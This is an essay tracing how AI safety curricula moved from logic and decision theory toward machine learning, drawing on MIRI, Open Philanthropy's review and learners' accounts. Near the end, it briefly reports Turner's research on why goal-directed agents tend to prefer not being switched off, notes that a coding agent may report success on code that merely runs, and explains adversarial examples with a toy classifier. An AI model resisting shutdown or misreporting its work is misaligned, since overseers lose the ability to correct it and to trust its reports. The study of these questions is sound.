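The review says there probably aren't any university courses in AI safety yet. This seems out of date, since the Fields Institute now lists lecture notes from courses at Harvard, Cornell and Toronto.

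### Logic and decision theory in the mathematical courses

Liokumovich lists logic last among the six areas whose techniques his Toronto course will use. The others are statistics and probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation and game theory. Students don't need formal coursework in any of them, though he suggests some optional reading beforehand. Their grade depends on a research project, and they should aim to make a new contribution to the field by the end of term.

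Most of the first six weeks are on deep learning and language models. Week seven covers game theory, including programs that read each other's code, such as FairBot. It also covers repeated games, bargaining and learning among several agents, so three hours of lectures can't leave much time for Löb's theorem.

In week nine of the course, students apply formal verification to neural networks. Helm had recommended the method for checking self-modifying AIs. Suppose part of a classifier computes 2*x* − *y*, and a positive result means "tank". At *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, the result is 1. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, the result can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it stays between 0.7 and 1.3. This proves, using only inequalities, that no attack of that size can change the answer from "tank". Such proofs are harder for real networks because these ranges tend to widen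 from layer to layer until they no longer guarantee anything.

After nine weeks of other material, week ten covers utility theory, sequential decisions and corrigibility, all of which are in Soares's 2014 guide. That guide had nothing on deep learning.

The Iliad Intensive comes closer to the old curriculum. Iliad lists agent foundations, AIXI and coherence among its topics for 2026. Coherence concerns whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then has A again but has spent $3. Arguments of this kind support the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms from Soares's guide.

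But participants also study deep learning, machine learning engineering, and singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how models learn, so the course adds agent theory to the newer subjects. Applicants don't have to know any particular branch of mathematics. In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad says it will select people by their estimated mathematical strength for its later programmes, including a three-week Intensive in Berkeley in August.

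Gergely and Kōshin offered a smaller, six-week course in mathematical alignment, at four hours a week. Its main requirement was the proficiency of a university mathematics student, with or without a degree. The course covered the first part of a path from classical learning theory to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The path later reaches infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and make decisions when none of one's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Even this path into agent foundations starts with learning theory rather than the sets and logic that Soares had started with.

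## The reasons given for the change

The guides contain little argument for putting machine learning first. Most of the reasons come from elsewhere, including a funder's review of MIRI's research, an interview with two engineers, and MIRI's accounts of its plans. Many are reasons to work on a different problem, which isn't always a reason to take different courses. Someone who switches from Löb's theorem to proving things about learning algorithms, for instance, still has to be good at proofs and may never need to train a large network.

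### Neural networks looked like the route to advanced AI

Leike briefly explained his order of subjects in 2016. He called reinforcement learning "currently the most promising approach for general intelligence" and credited neural networks with recent breakthroughs in computer vision and speech recognition. He also warned that deep learning was moving so fast that its textbooks would probably soon be outdated. That is a reason to learn the slower-moving parts of the subject, such as statistics, at least as well as the newest methods.

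Paul Christiano made a fuller argument that November in his essay *Prosaic AI alignment*. He thought people might build general AI by scaling up methods much like existing ones, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He therefore argued that safety researchers should try to make such systems safe.

Catherine Olsson expressed a similar view in an interview for *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). She said that many people would like to build an AI by hand and know how every piece works, but in deep learning, developers give a system a lot of data, and what it learns isn't exactly what they wanted.

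The forecast has held up well so far, but it didn't settle the argument with MIRI, because Soares accepted much of it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), he wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He used logic to study reasoning in general and thought the results would apply to systems that don't reason by proving theorems.

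By 2022 advisers were also arguing from what researchers did, whereas Leike's remark was about what future AI would be like. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from that year, tells everyone who wants to do empirical work to learn basic deep learning, because it is by far the dominant approach within machine learning, which is itself dominant within AI safety. This is a good practical reason for a newcomer who wants colleagues and a job, but it is weaker evidence that the field chose well, since the advisers' own lists had helped bring about that dominance.

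### Researchers could test safety ideas by experiment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, came out in June 2016, two months before Leike's syllabus. It described safety problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. Leike listed it first among four papers he recommended to PhD students looking for a research problem, though two of the other three were MIRI's research agendas.

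An experiment by OpenAI's safety team in the following years shows what had become possible. The team wanted a simulated robot, essentially one big leg, to do a backflip. Ziegler explained that it is surprisingly hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. The team instead showed a person two short clips at a time and asked which was better. After a few hundred answers, the system had learned what the person wanted well enough to do the flip.

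A standard way to learn from such answers is to train a network that gives each clip a score, and to turn the scores into a prediction:

P(person prefers left) = e^*r*(left) / (e^*r*(left) + e^*r*(right))

If the network scores the left clip 2 and the right clip 1, it predicts that the person will choose the left one with a probability of 0.73. If the person chooses the right clip, training lowers the left score and raises the right score by an amount proportional to 0.73. If the person chooses the left clip, training does the opposite, by an amount proportional to only 0.27, because the network already favored that clip. The robot then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's score as its reward.

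The backflip experiment tested whether people can teach a goal they can't write down, which is one small part of value learning. No proof could have shown that a few hundred comparisons would be enough. The method worked for a task that a person can judge by watching, but the experiment didn't show what to do when nobody can tell which of two results is better.

Olsson's own team studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1, add up the results, and answer "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.001, upwards where the weight is +1 and downwards where it is −1, raises the total by 10. Nobody would see the difference in the picture, but the answer changes if the original total was between −10 and 0.

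Olsson didn't expect anyone to attack a real system by changing every pixel slightly, but she called this kind of attack a valuable toy problem on which researchers could sharpen their concepts. Soares defended MIRI's logical models in much the same way. The experimenters were also working on toy problems, but they had the advantage of studying them in real networks of a kind that people were already using.

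This reason bears directly on coursework, because running such experiments requires knowing how to train a network. But it covers only some questions. 80,000 Hours introduced Olsson's guide by pointing out that abstract mathematics isn't the best way to tackle every question in the field, and that coding experiments suit some of them. Olsson described proving theorems in decision theory as completely different work from deep reinforcement learning. She advised people to decide what they thought would matter, given where they expected the world to go, and then learn the skills for that.

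### Safety teams were short of engineers

80,000 Hours added that some safety teams wanted to hire more and more engineers to write the experiments. Ziegler's career suggested that engineering was an unusually quick way into the field. He had left a Stanford PhD that might have taken six years, and he got a job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation. Wiblin and Harris report that he worked from a list of 50 important papers, read one or two a day, and reproduced a handful, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. MIRI also offered him a job. Both he and Olsson thought others could do the same.

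In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and cited Andy Jones's post *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. 80,000 Hours also wrote in the note that readers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

The shortage is a strong reason to learn to program, but a weaker one to take machine learning courses. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* quotes Anthropic's view that long experience writing code is the hard part and that machine learning is "the easy bit, we can teach that". The guide therefore suggests that strong software engineers consider applying immediately. If Anthropic was right, a student with two free years should have spent most of them writing software and could have learned much of the deep learning after starting work.

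The same guide shows that theoretical research had few junior jobs. It adapts researcher Rohin Shah's distinction between people who lead research projects and people who carry them out. In May 2022 its author knew of only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, that hired people to carry out theoretical projects. For experimental projects, the guide gives four organisations as examples. A newcomer who had studied logic therefore usually had to propose and lead their own research from the start, while one who had learned to run experiments could join somebody else's. This gave even newcomers who thought both kinds of research equally valuable a good reason to train for experimental work.

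Engineers and their employers gave most of this advice, and employers benefit when more people train for the jobs they need to fill. Unlike the other reasons, a shortage is temporary, because it depends on how many people have already followed the advice and how much of the work still needs a person.

### Practice gives faster feedback than theory

Olsson thought that people with a concrete plan find out sooner whether it is working. She told listeners to "just dive in", a phrase she took from an essay by Soares. Deep reinforcement learning was almost Ziegler's first serious machine learning project. He studied probability, statistics and linear algebra as he needed them, and considered this more efficient than learning all the basics first. He later said that he should have spent a little more time on the mathematics and concepts.

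Ngo's 2022 advice to put projects before his full curriculum was similar. Shah's classification includes a related warning that people who lead theoretical research need especially good judgement and a strong knowledge of alignment, because they lack "feedback loops from reality".

Mathematics is good for checking whether a piece of work is correct, and a student who tries to prove a theorem can often tell within an hour that the proof has a gap. But theorists and experimenters alike may wait years to find out whether their work will help to make advanced AI safe. A rising score in a video game shows that the program is learning the game, but not whether the same method will control a much more capable system. Ngo acknowledged this difficulty when he wrote that alignment research aims to shape the goals of systems that don't exist yet, and he told readers to form their own views about which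 techniques might still work on them.

Faster feedback is a reason to practise more and read less in any subject, and a logic student can do this by working through exercises. Faster feedback favours machine learning over logic only if lessons from present models carry over to later ones, so this argument depends on the forecast about neural networks.

### Outside reviewers doubted MIRI's results

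In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, investigated whether to give MIRI enough money to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI chose five recent papers and results on agent foundations, favouring work by its newer staff because the funder had asked it to. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assessed them. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

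Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. One such claim is that some very late digit of π is a 5. Ordinary probability theory assumes that every deduction has already been made, so it allows only a probability of 0 or 1. But someone who has looked at many digits and noticed no pattern would sensibly answer 1 in 10.

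The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for a paper on getting a proof-checking program to reason about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that even solving the agenda's problems would do less to reduce the risks of AI than other research would. It described the second conclusion as particularly tentative.

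The advisers agreed most strongly on a conditional point. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some invented numbers show how much depends on the condition. Let *p* be the probability of that outcome. Suppose logical research is worth 0 if it happens and 10 if it doesn't, while research on neural networks is worth 5 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. The expected values are:

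Logic: 10 × (1 − *p*)

Neural networks: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

Logic is the better choice when *p* is below 9/14, or about 64%. Two people who agree about the quality of MIRI's research could therefore give students opposite advice if one put *p* at 40% and the other at 80%. A low value of *p* was much easier to defend in 2016 than it is now.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It made a grant at all partly because it doubted its own judgement. Few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it.

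### Soares's reply

Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He accepted that two of the papers weren't compelling on their own, and called one of the more critical reviews "quite good". The papers mattered to MIRI because of how they related to each other. One gave a method that kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another never added up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learned from patterns, as in the case of π. The simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to its later paper on logical induction.

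Soares said MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating claims like "this program outputs 7" and working out what follows from them. He said MIRI would switch to better tools when they became available. One reviewer objected that real systems would rely on rules of thumb. Soares answered that if the rules approximate a method that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He added that the paradoxes of self-reference aren't confined to systems based on logic.

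Another reviewer gave work on double Q-learning as an example of better research. Ordinary Q-learning, the method with the update formula described earlier, tends to overestimate how good its options are because it takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both really worth 0, and the program's estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is −1 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two separate sets of estimates, using one to pick an action and the other to estimate its value. In this example, the average is then the correct value, 0. Other researchers had applied double Q-learning to deep networks and improved their performance. The reviewer thought this kind of work could matter for safety because a similar error might make a reasoning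 system overconfident.

Soares agreed that this was a good area for research, but thought that machine learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could add less there. He named two deeper disagreements with the advisers: he was more pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could more easily change what kind of AI people build first. Developers have continued to scale up neural networks since 2016, which is evidence against the second belief.

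### How much the review supports different courses

MIRI had predicted lukewarm reviews. For one paper, Soares gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would find it good, 60% middling and 20% bad. MIRI also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, their reaction is weak evidence about whether it had. Suppose a reviewer had an 80% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI had made progress and a 90% chance if it hadn't. An unimpressed review should then lower a 50% estimate that MIRI had made progress only to 47%. This defence works better against the reviewers' general impressions than against specific objections, such as the point about deep learning.

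Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in a second paper incorrect. One reviewer found serious gaps in its proof and wrote that it couldn't be established whether the results were valid, though the gaps were probably fixable. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

The reviews touch on the researchers' training in only a few places. One outside reviewer called MIRI's researchers smart but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another thought the second paper should have used an existing framework for online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and later gets feedback on whether they were right. An adviser wondered whether MIRI knew the relevant literature well enough. Soares replied that the differences from standard work mattered for MIRI's purposes,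 but admitted that its notation was needlessly unusual because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

The three reviewers' comments are a good argument for teaching future theorists more statistics and learning theory, and *Understanding Machine Learning*, the textbook MIRI added to its guide, suits that purpose well. The comments give no reason to teach theorists PyTorch, and none of the reviewers suggested that knowing less logic would have helped.

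Open Philanthropy soon increased its support for MIRI. *Open Philanthropy's Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of the logical induction work by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now had more reason to think the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. The 2016 review alone therefore doesn't fully represent expert opinion on the logic research.

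### MIRI changed its own research

In 2013 MIRI wanted great mathematicians more than great programmers. In 2017 it was looking for exceptional software engineers to try out some ideas in code (*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, 2017). Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but now had projects, begun in 2017, on which good engineers could make progress. Applicants didn't need a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning.

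In these projects, MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to deep learning, which trains networks by small adjustments to their weights. Soares didn't expect the result to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. He thought systems like the existing ones would be too opaque to make safe, even if researchers made them much more robust.

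MIRI's programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional language, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. A type is a label for the kind of thing a piece of a program is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Before the program runs, a checker rejects any step that doesn't fit the types, such as dividing a name by 3. In richer type systems, a type can express a mathematical claim, and a program of that type is a proof of the claim. Soares advertised the work partly for its clear feedback on questions like "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?"

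MIRI's change of direction is thus a reason to learn to program, but it is closer to Helm's 2013 list, which recommended functional programming, than to ARENA's course. The 2014 guide's optional reading also included type theory. MIRI kept most of the new results private, so an outsider couldn't have prepared for the work by reading about it.

The projects didn't succeed. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the one he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought they had been moving too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive. This result came after three years of work, which makes it a fairly good example of the slow feedback that Shah warns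 about in his classification.

MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals and expected their next projects to differ from the popular ones. In January 2024, Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's top priority would now be to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

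That June the Agent Foundations team left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee giving a personal view still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it had led to essentially nothing.

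MIRI moved away from agent foundations mainly because its leaders thought time was running out, not because they endorsed machine learning courses. A shortage of time counts against any long course of study. Jeremy Gillen, who has since joined several former members of the MIRI team at an organisation called Resolution, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He thinks the same of most AI safety work.

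### Which reasons came first

Only some of these reasons can have influenced Leike's syllabus of August 2016. *Concrete Problems* was already out, and MIRI had announced its machine learning agenda in May. Open Philanthropy's verdict became public shortly after the syllabus. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the grant to August, but MIRI (2016) announced it on 6 September. The verdict may still be linked to the syllabus through Dewey, who spent those 100 hours on MIRI's agenda and also contributed to the syllabus. Christiano's essay came three months after the syllabus.

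MIRI was looking for software engineers by 2017, and 80,000 Hours reported the wider demand for them in 2018. Neither can explain why Leike put machine learning first, but both help explain the guides that followed. MIRI's search, for example, began more than a year before the notice that directed engineers to skip its old reading list. The remarks about feedback loops and dominant methods are from 2022, when machine learning already came first almost everywhere, so they are better evidence of why advisers kept putting it first than of why they started.

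The reasons also came from a small circle. All four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Christiano, Leike and Amodei co-wrote the paper behind the backflip experiment. Amodei led OpenAI's safety team and, according to 80,000 Hours, advised Ziegler on what to study before Ziegler joined the team. They knew the subject well and were quite possibly right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

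### Coding agents and the value of practice

The statements about a shortage of engineers date from 2018 to 2022. By 2026, some laboratories reported that AI models were writing most of their code. This makes it less obvious that a newcomer should spend months implementing algorithms.

There is a good case for spending less time reproducing papers. Olsson recommended practising on well-known algorithms, which coding agents are most likely to get right because so many examples exist. Ziegler spent two to ten days on each algorithm, and a beginner who hands that work to an agent could use the time to run more experiments. Reproducing a paper is also weaker evidence for employers than it used to be, because they can no longer assume that the applicant wrote the code.

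The case for continuing rests on how Ziegler spent most of his time once a program was partly working. He tested it on very easy tasks first, read the code for mistakes, and compared small details with a trusted version. He also tracked the program's average entropy, which is Shannon's formula applied to the probabilities of its possible actions. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 2 bits. If the program chooses one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A fall like that in the first minutes of training suggests that the program has settled on one action before trying the others enough. The code still runs, so an agent told only to make it run may report success.

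How much time agents save therefore depends on how much of the work is checking. Suppose a project takes 200 hours, 120 for writing code and 80 for checking the results. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the project takes 12 + 80 = 92 hours. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 80 hours unless the agent could also take over the checking. People who have never debugged a machine learning program may also take longer to check the results, or may not realize they need to.

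Even with language models to help, Nanda's 2025 guide still sets aside up to a month for the basics, close to the five weeks of full-time work in Olsson's guide. ARENA still tests applicants' coding in 2026. The guide and the test are consistent with the view that practice now matters mainly for learning to judge code and results. On that view, a few weeks of implementation are still worthwhile, but the earlier shortage of programmers no longer justifies many months of it.

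AI agents may also speed up theoretical work, which would weaken the practical case for choosing experiments. For example, agents wrote most of the Lean proofs about FairBot and related programs. Gillen says his team joined Resolution partly for the chance to speed up research with AI, though he isn't sure how much it will help.

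## What learners and programmes report

Nate Soares and Daniel Ziegler both went from programming to a job in AI safety after a few months of study. Soares mostly read logic textbooks, while Ziegler mostly wrote reinforcement learning programs. Both left fairly exact records of what they did and how long it took. ARENA provides figures for groups by surveying its participants at the start and end of each boot camp.

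### Soares and the logic textbooks

Soares was a programmer at Google when he began working through Helm's list in August 2013. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he reports that he read seven textbooks between 11 August and 12 December, finishing five, in just under 500 hours. He kept his job throughout, studying for 30 to 40 hours in most weeks and 5 to 15 hours a week in November, when he was also writing a novel. These weekly figures add up to between 420 and 600 hours, so his total is plausible.

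Two of the books were on cognitive science and biased judgement. Soares later thought neither was particularly relevant to MIRI's research, and a year later he left both subjects out of his own guide. The other five were on category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and logic, and provability logic.

He read them in an order he regretted. In *On learning difficult things*, which he wrote about ten weeks in, he explains that he went straight from short books on category theory and set theory to *Model Theory*, with no practice in formal logic. Each chapter took him about three readings:

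1. After the first, he could check every step of a proof but didn't understand what was going on.
2. After the second, he knew what the theorems meant, but they seemed to come in no particular order.
3. After the third, he could see what problem each theorem solved and why anyone had wanted it.

A standard argument in model theory shows the gap between these stages. By the compactness theorem, if every finite selection from a list of axioms can be true together, so can the whole list. One can add to the axioms of arithmetic a new symbol *c* and the axioms *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2 and so on. Any finite selection from this combined list contains only finitely many of the new axioms, so some ordinary number is large enough to serve as *c*. The whole list can therefore be true together, in a structure where *c* is larger than every ordinary number. A student can follow all of this and still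 wonder why anybody would want such a structure. Its existence shows that no axioms in first-order logic can describe the ordinary whole numbers and nothing else.

While reading *Model Theory*, Soares spent only 30–50% of his study time actually studying, compared with his usual rate, which he guessed was 80%. He then read a logic textbook and found it "a cakewalk". He advised people with a similar background to read *Naive Set Theory* first, then *Computability and Logic*, then two chapters of *Model Theory*. He used the same order in his 2014 guide, so at least part of its structure seems to come from his own trouble with *Model Theory*.

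Soares lost more time to small mistakes than to hard ideas. For example, he would miss that a formula was a disjunction ("P or Q"), and a reader who takes "P or Q" for "P and Q" will find a correct proof baffling. He spent hours stuck on slips that someone looking over his shoulder could have fixed in seconds. His main advice was to study with a friend, who doesn't need to know more as long as the two make different mistakes. If two people each misread one line in 20, independently of each other, both will misread the same line only once in 400.

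In December, MIRI invited him to the first two days of a workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He helped Benja Fallenstein discover a result about tiling agents. He became a MIRI research associate within weeks, a full-time research fellow about a month later, and executive director fourteen months after that.

The workshop is better evidence than a learner's own opinion of his progress, because other researchers could see whether he was useful. But Soares says that he "certainly wasn't starting from a blank slate". He had a computer science degree, had won regional mathematics competitions at school, had taken a course in real analysis, and had been reading about type theory and category theory for years. He also says he had shown his ability and drive to the right people. He had been posting reviews of the textbooks since at least 19 September, when his *Book Review*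 of *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* appeared on LessWrong and Yudkowsky commented on it. Someone who read the same books without posting reviews might have learned as much but never heard from MIRI.

The pace was hard on him. His work at Google went from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. He thought someone could keep that pace longer than he had, but he didn't plan to try it himself.

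### What Turner remembered

Alex Turner was a PhD student in Oregon when he began working through MIRI's guide in 2018. By then the guide included machine learning, and he added books he chose himself, so he only partly followed the logic route. He reviewed *Naive Set Theory* first, then the standard AI textbook, then books on linear algebra, statistics, analysis and reinforcement learning. He got to *Computability and Logic* only after these.

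In the first months he finished about one textbook a month. A few years later he concluded that he had learned how to write proofs and read mathematics quickly, but had forgotten almost all the definitions and theorems he didn't use. He remembered real analysis because he needed it for his research. In early 2020 an interviewer asked him to solve an integral that required only a school-level technique, and he couldn't, although he had revised calculus the previous spring.

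His remedy was a flashcard program that shows each card at growing intervals. If the gap starts at one day and doubles after every correct answer, a new card comes up eight times in the first year, on days 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255. Somebody who adds five cards a day and remembers them all will be doing about 40 reviews a day by the end of the year, compared with more than 1,800 if they went through the whole pile daily.

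Forgetting is a bigger problem for a long list of prerequisites than for a short one. A student who reads about model theory two years before needing it may have to learn it again, while someone who looks things up during a project uses them the same week. But Turner did keep the skill of writing proofs and reading them fluently, which is close to what Helm had hoped students would get from set theory.

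Turner was more critical of himself in 2022, at the end of his PhD. He thought he had spent too long trying to catch up with researchers who knew more than he did. A list of subjects such as topology always gave him a clear next step, and he would have felt adrift without one. He also thought he had stuck to problems with clear boundaries because it felt good to prove theorems, and had put off working out how the parts of the alignment problem fit together. Any structured course could have this effect, including one in machine learning.

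Turner was still proud of the mathematics he had learned, and of his theorems on why agents with very different goals tend to seek power. In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a ¾ chance that its favourite requires staying on, even though survival is not part of the goal. The theorems cover much more general cases, and someone who had only trained neural networks would have found them hard to prove.

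Turner's later work was more experimental. He and participants in the MATS programme studied the internals of a network that solves mazes. In 2024 he wrote that AI had taken a different path from the one he had imagined as a student. By 2025 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His career can't show which of the books helped most, because he studied both logic and reinforcement learning and has since changed his mind about AI.

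Other people have also mixed the two kinds of material. In a comment on *How educational courses help build fields*, someone drafting a theory course planned to borrow from MIRI's guide and Alignment 201, among other sources. They thought that even in a theory course, participants would probably benefit from some basic machine learning.

### A reader's review changed MIRI's guide

In July 2017 a LessWrong *Book Review* recommended that MIRI replace its discrete mathematics textbook, by Kenneth Rosen, with *Mathematics for Computer Science*, a free book that MIT uses for its introductory course. MIRI had made the change by March 2019. Someone later commented under the review that they had updated the guide "based on this suggestion", which is direct evidence that the review caused the change.

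The reviewer's main argument was about two kinds of proof, which he called "mundane" and "witchcraft". His example was a gambler who bets until he reaches a target or goes broke. To use invented numbers, he might start with $2, bet $1 at a time with a 40% chance of winning each bet, and stop at $4 or $0.

A mundane proof starts from the obvious place. Write P₁, P₂ and P₃ for the chance of reaching $4 from $1, $2 and $3. Looking one bet ahead gives:

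P₁ = 0.4 × P₂

P₃ = 0.4 + 0.6 × P₂

P₂ = 0.4 × P₃ + 0.6 × P₁

Putting the first two equations into the third gives P₂ = 0.16 + 0.48 × P₂, so P₂ is about 0.31.

The other proof uses Pascal's idea of revaluing the gambler's money so that every bet becomes fair. Here, *k* dollars are worth 1.5^*k*. The average value after a bet is 0.4 × 1.5^(*k*+1) + 0.6 × 1.5^(*k*−1), which equals 1.5^*k*. The starting value, 1.5² = 2.25, must then equal the average final value, P₂ × 1.5⁴ + (1 − P₂) × 1. This again gives P₂ ≈ 0.31. The method works just as easily for a target of $1,000, though few students would think of it by themselves.

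The reviewer preferred mundane proofs because readers can get good practice by trying to find them before looking at the answer. *Mathematics for Computer Science* gives both proofs in this case. He thought another candidate, *Concrete Mathematics*, relied on tricks far too often. A commenter replied that the trick stops looking like magic once a book explains its purpose.

The evidence for the change was thin. The reviewer had read the book he recommended but only one section of Rosen's, and a commenter objected that nobody could judge a huge book from one section. The same commenter strongly advised against *Mathematics for Computer Science* for self-study because it has no solutions to the exercises, which matters because most of the guide's readers study alone. Another commenter, who had learned to write proofs from Rosen, still thought the change made sense for the people MIRI had in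 mind.

### Six weeks of deep reinforcement learning

Ziegler started in January 2018. According to the case study in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), he had strong software engineering skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning. "Basic" may slightly understate his knowledge, since he had a computer science degree from MIT and had started a machine learning PhD at Stanford. On Amodei's advice, he spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning with a housemate.

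They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one separately and half an hour discussing it. This took 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of six 40-hour weeks. Ziegler also reviewed some basic machine learning and trained a few networks on images and text, but programming was the most important part.

The two of them implemented a handful of algorithms from two families. The first is Q-learning. They implemented DQN, which replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network, then added double Q-learning and prioritised replay. In prioritised replay, the program stores its past experience and returns more often to the steps it predicted badly. In the simplest version, a step with an error of 4 comes up four times as often as a step with an error of 1.

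The second family, policy gradients, adjusts the probability of each action directly. If an action turns out better than expected, the program makes it more likely. The danger is that a single lucky result changes the program's behaviour too much. An algorithm called PPO prevents this by limiting the benefit of each change. It scores a change by

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is how much better the action turned out than expected, and clip(ρ) is ρ kept between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the old probability was 0.5 and A is 1. Raising the probability to 0.6 raises the score from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further leaves the score at 1.2, so the program has no reason to go beyond 0.6 in that update.

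Ziegler and his housemate tried their programs on tasks that ranged from balancing a pole on a moving cart to playing the Atari game Breakout. They worked on their version of PPO until it performed nearly as well as the one OpenAI had published. To do this, they went through OpenAI's code for small details that a paper may not mention, such as how it rescales the inputs. If one input is an angle of around 0.1 and another is a speed of around 50, an untrained network will respond almost entirely to the speed unless the programmer puts them on a similar scale.

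After six weeks Ziegler could discuss the trade-offs between the algorithms and turn the mathematics in a paper into working code. He interviewed at OpenAI and got the job. Wiblin and Harris report that he considered the interview the key to his success, and had practised exactly what he knew he would need to do. His only stated regret was not spending a little more time on the concepts and mathematics of machine learning.

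Ziegler's method probably worked so well because he was preparing for a particular job. The head of the team he wanted to join had advised him on what to study, and the team used mostly reinforcement learning. When Wiblin interviewed him, Ziegler had been at OpenAI for only about four months. By then he could tell that his preparation had been adequate for the job, but he probably couldn't yet tell which gaps would matter in harder research.

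Soares's and Ziegler's accounts agree most clearly on how to study. Both spent much of their time on exercises or code and filled gaps in the basics as they found them. Soares found this slow and wished he had read a logic textbook first, while Ziegler considered it efficient. One possible reason for the difference is that Ziegler had someone to work with, whereas Soares wanted a study partner and couldn't find one.

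Their results are much weaker evidence about which subject to choose, because they prepared for different work, at different organisations, more than four years apart. Both were already very good at programming or mathematics, and both succeeded. If 100 people had tried each route, and 30 had succeeded with one and 10 with the other, the successful ones could still have written the same accounts.

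### ARENA's surveys

ARENA has participants work in pairs, which it forms with an algorithm based partly on their daily feedback. It surveyed all 29 participants in its January–February 2026 round and all 26 who finished the May–June round. They rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), before and after the course. ARENA and its later report give these averages:

| Skill | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
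|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluating language models | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Building a DQN program | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Building a PPO program | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |

Participants almost certainly learned a lot. Every average rose by at least 2.3 points in both rounds, and it would be strange if five weeks of full-time practice had no effect. The size of the gains is less certain, because nobody tested the participants at the end.

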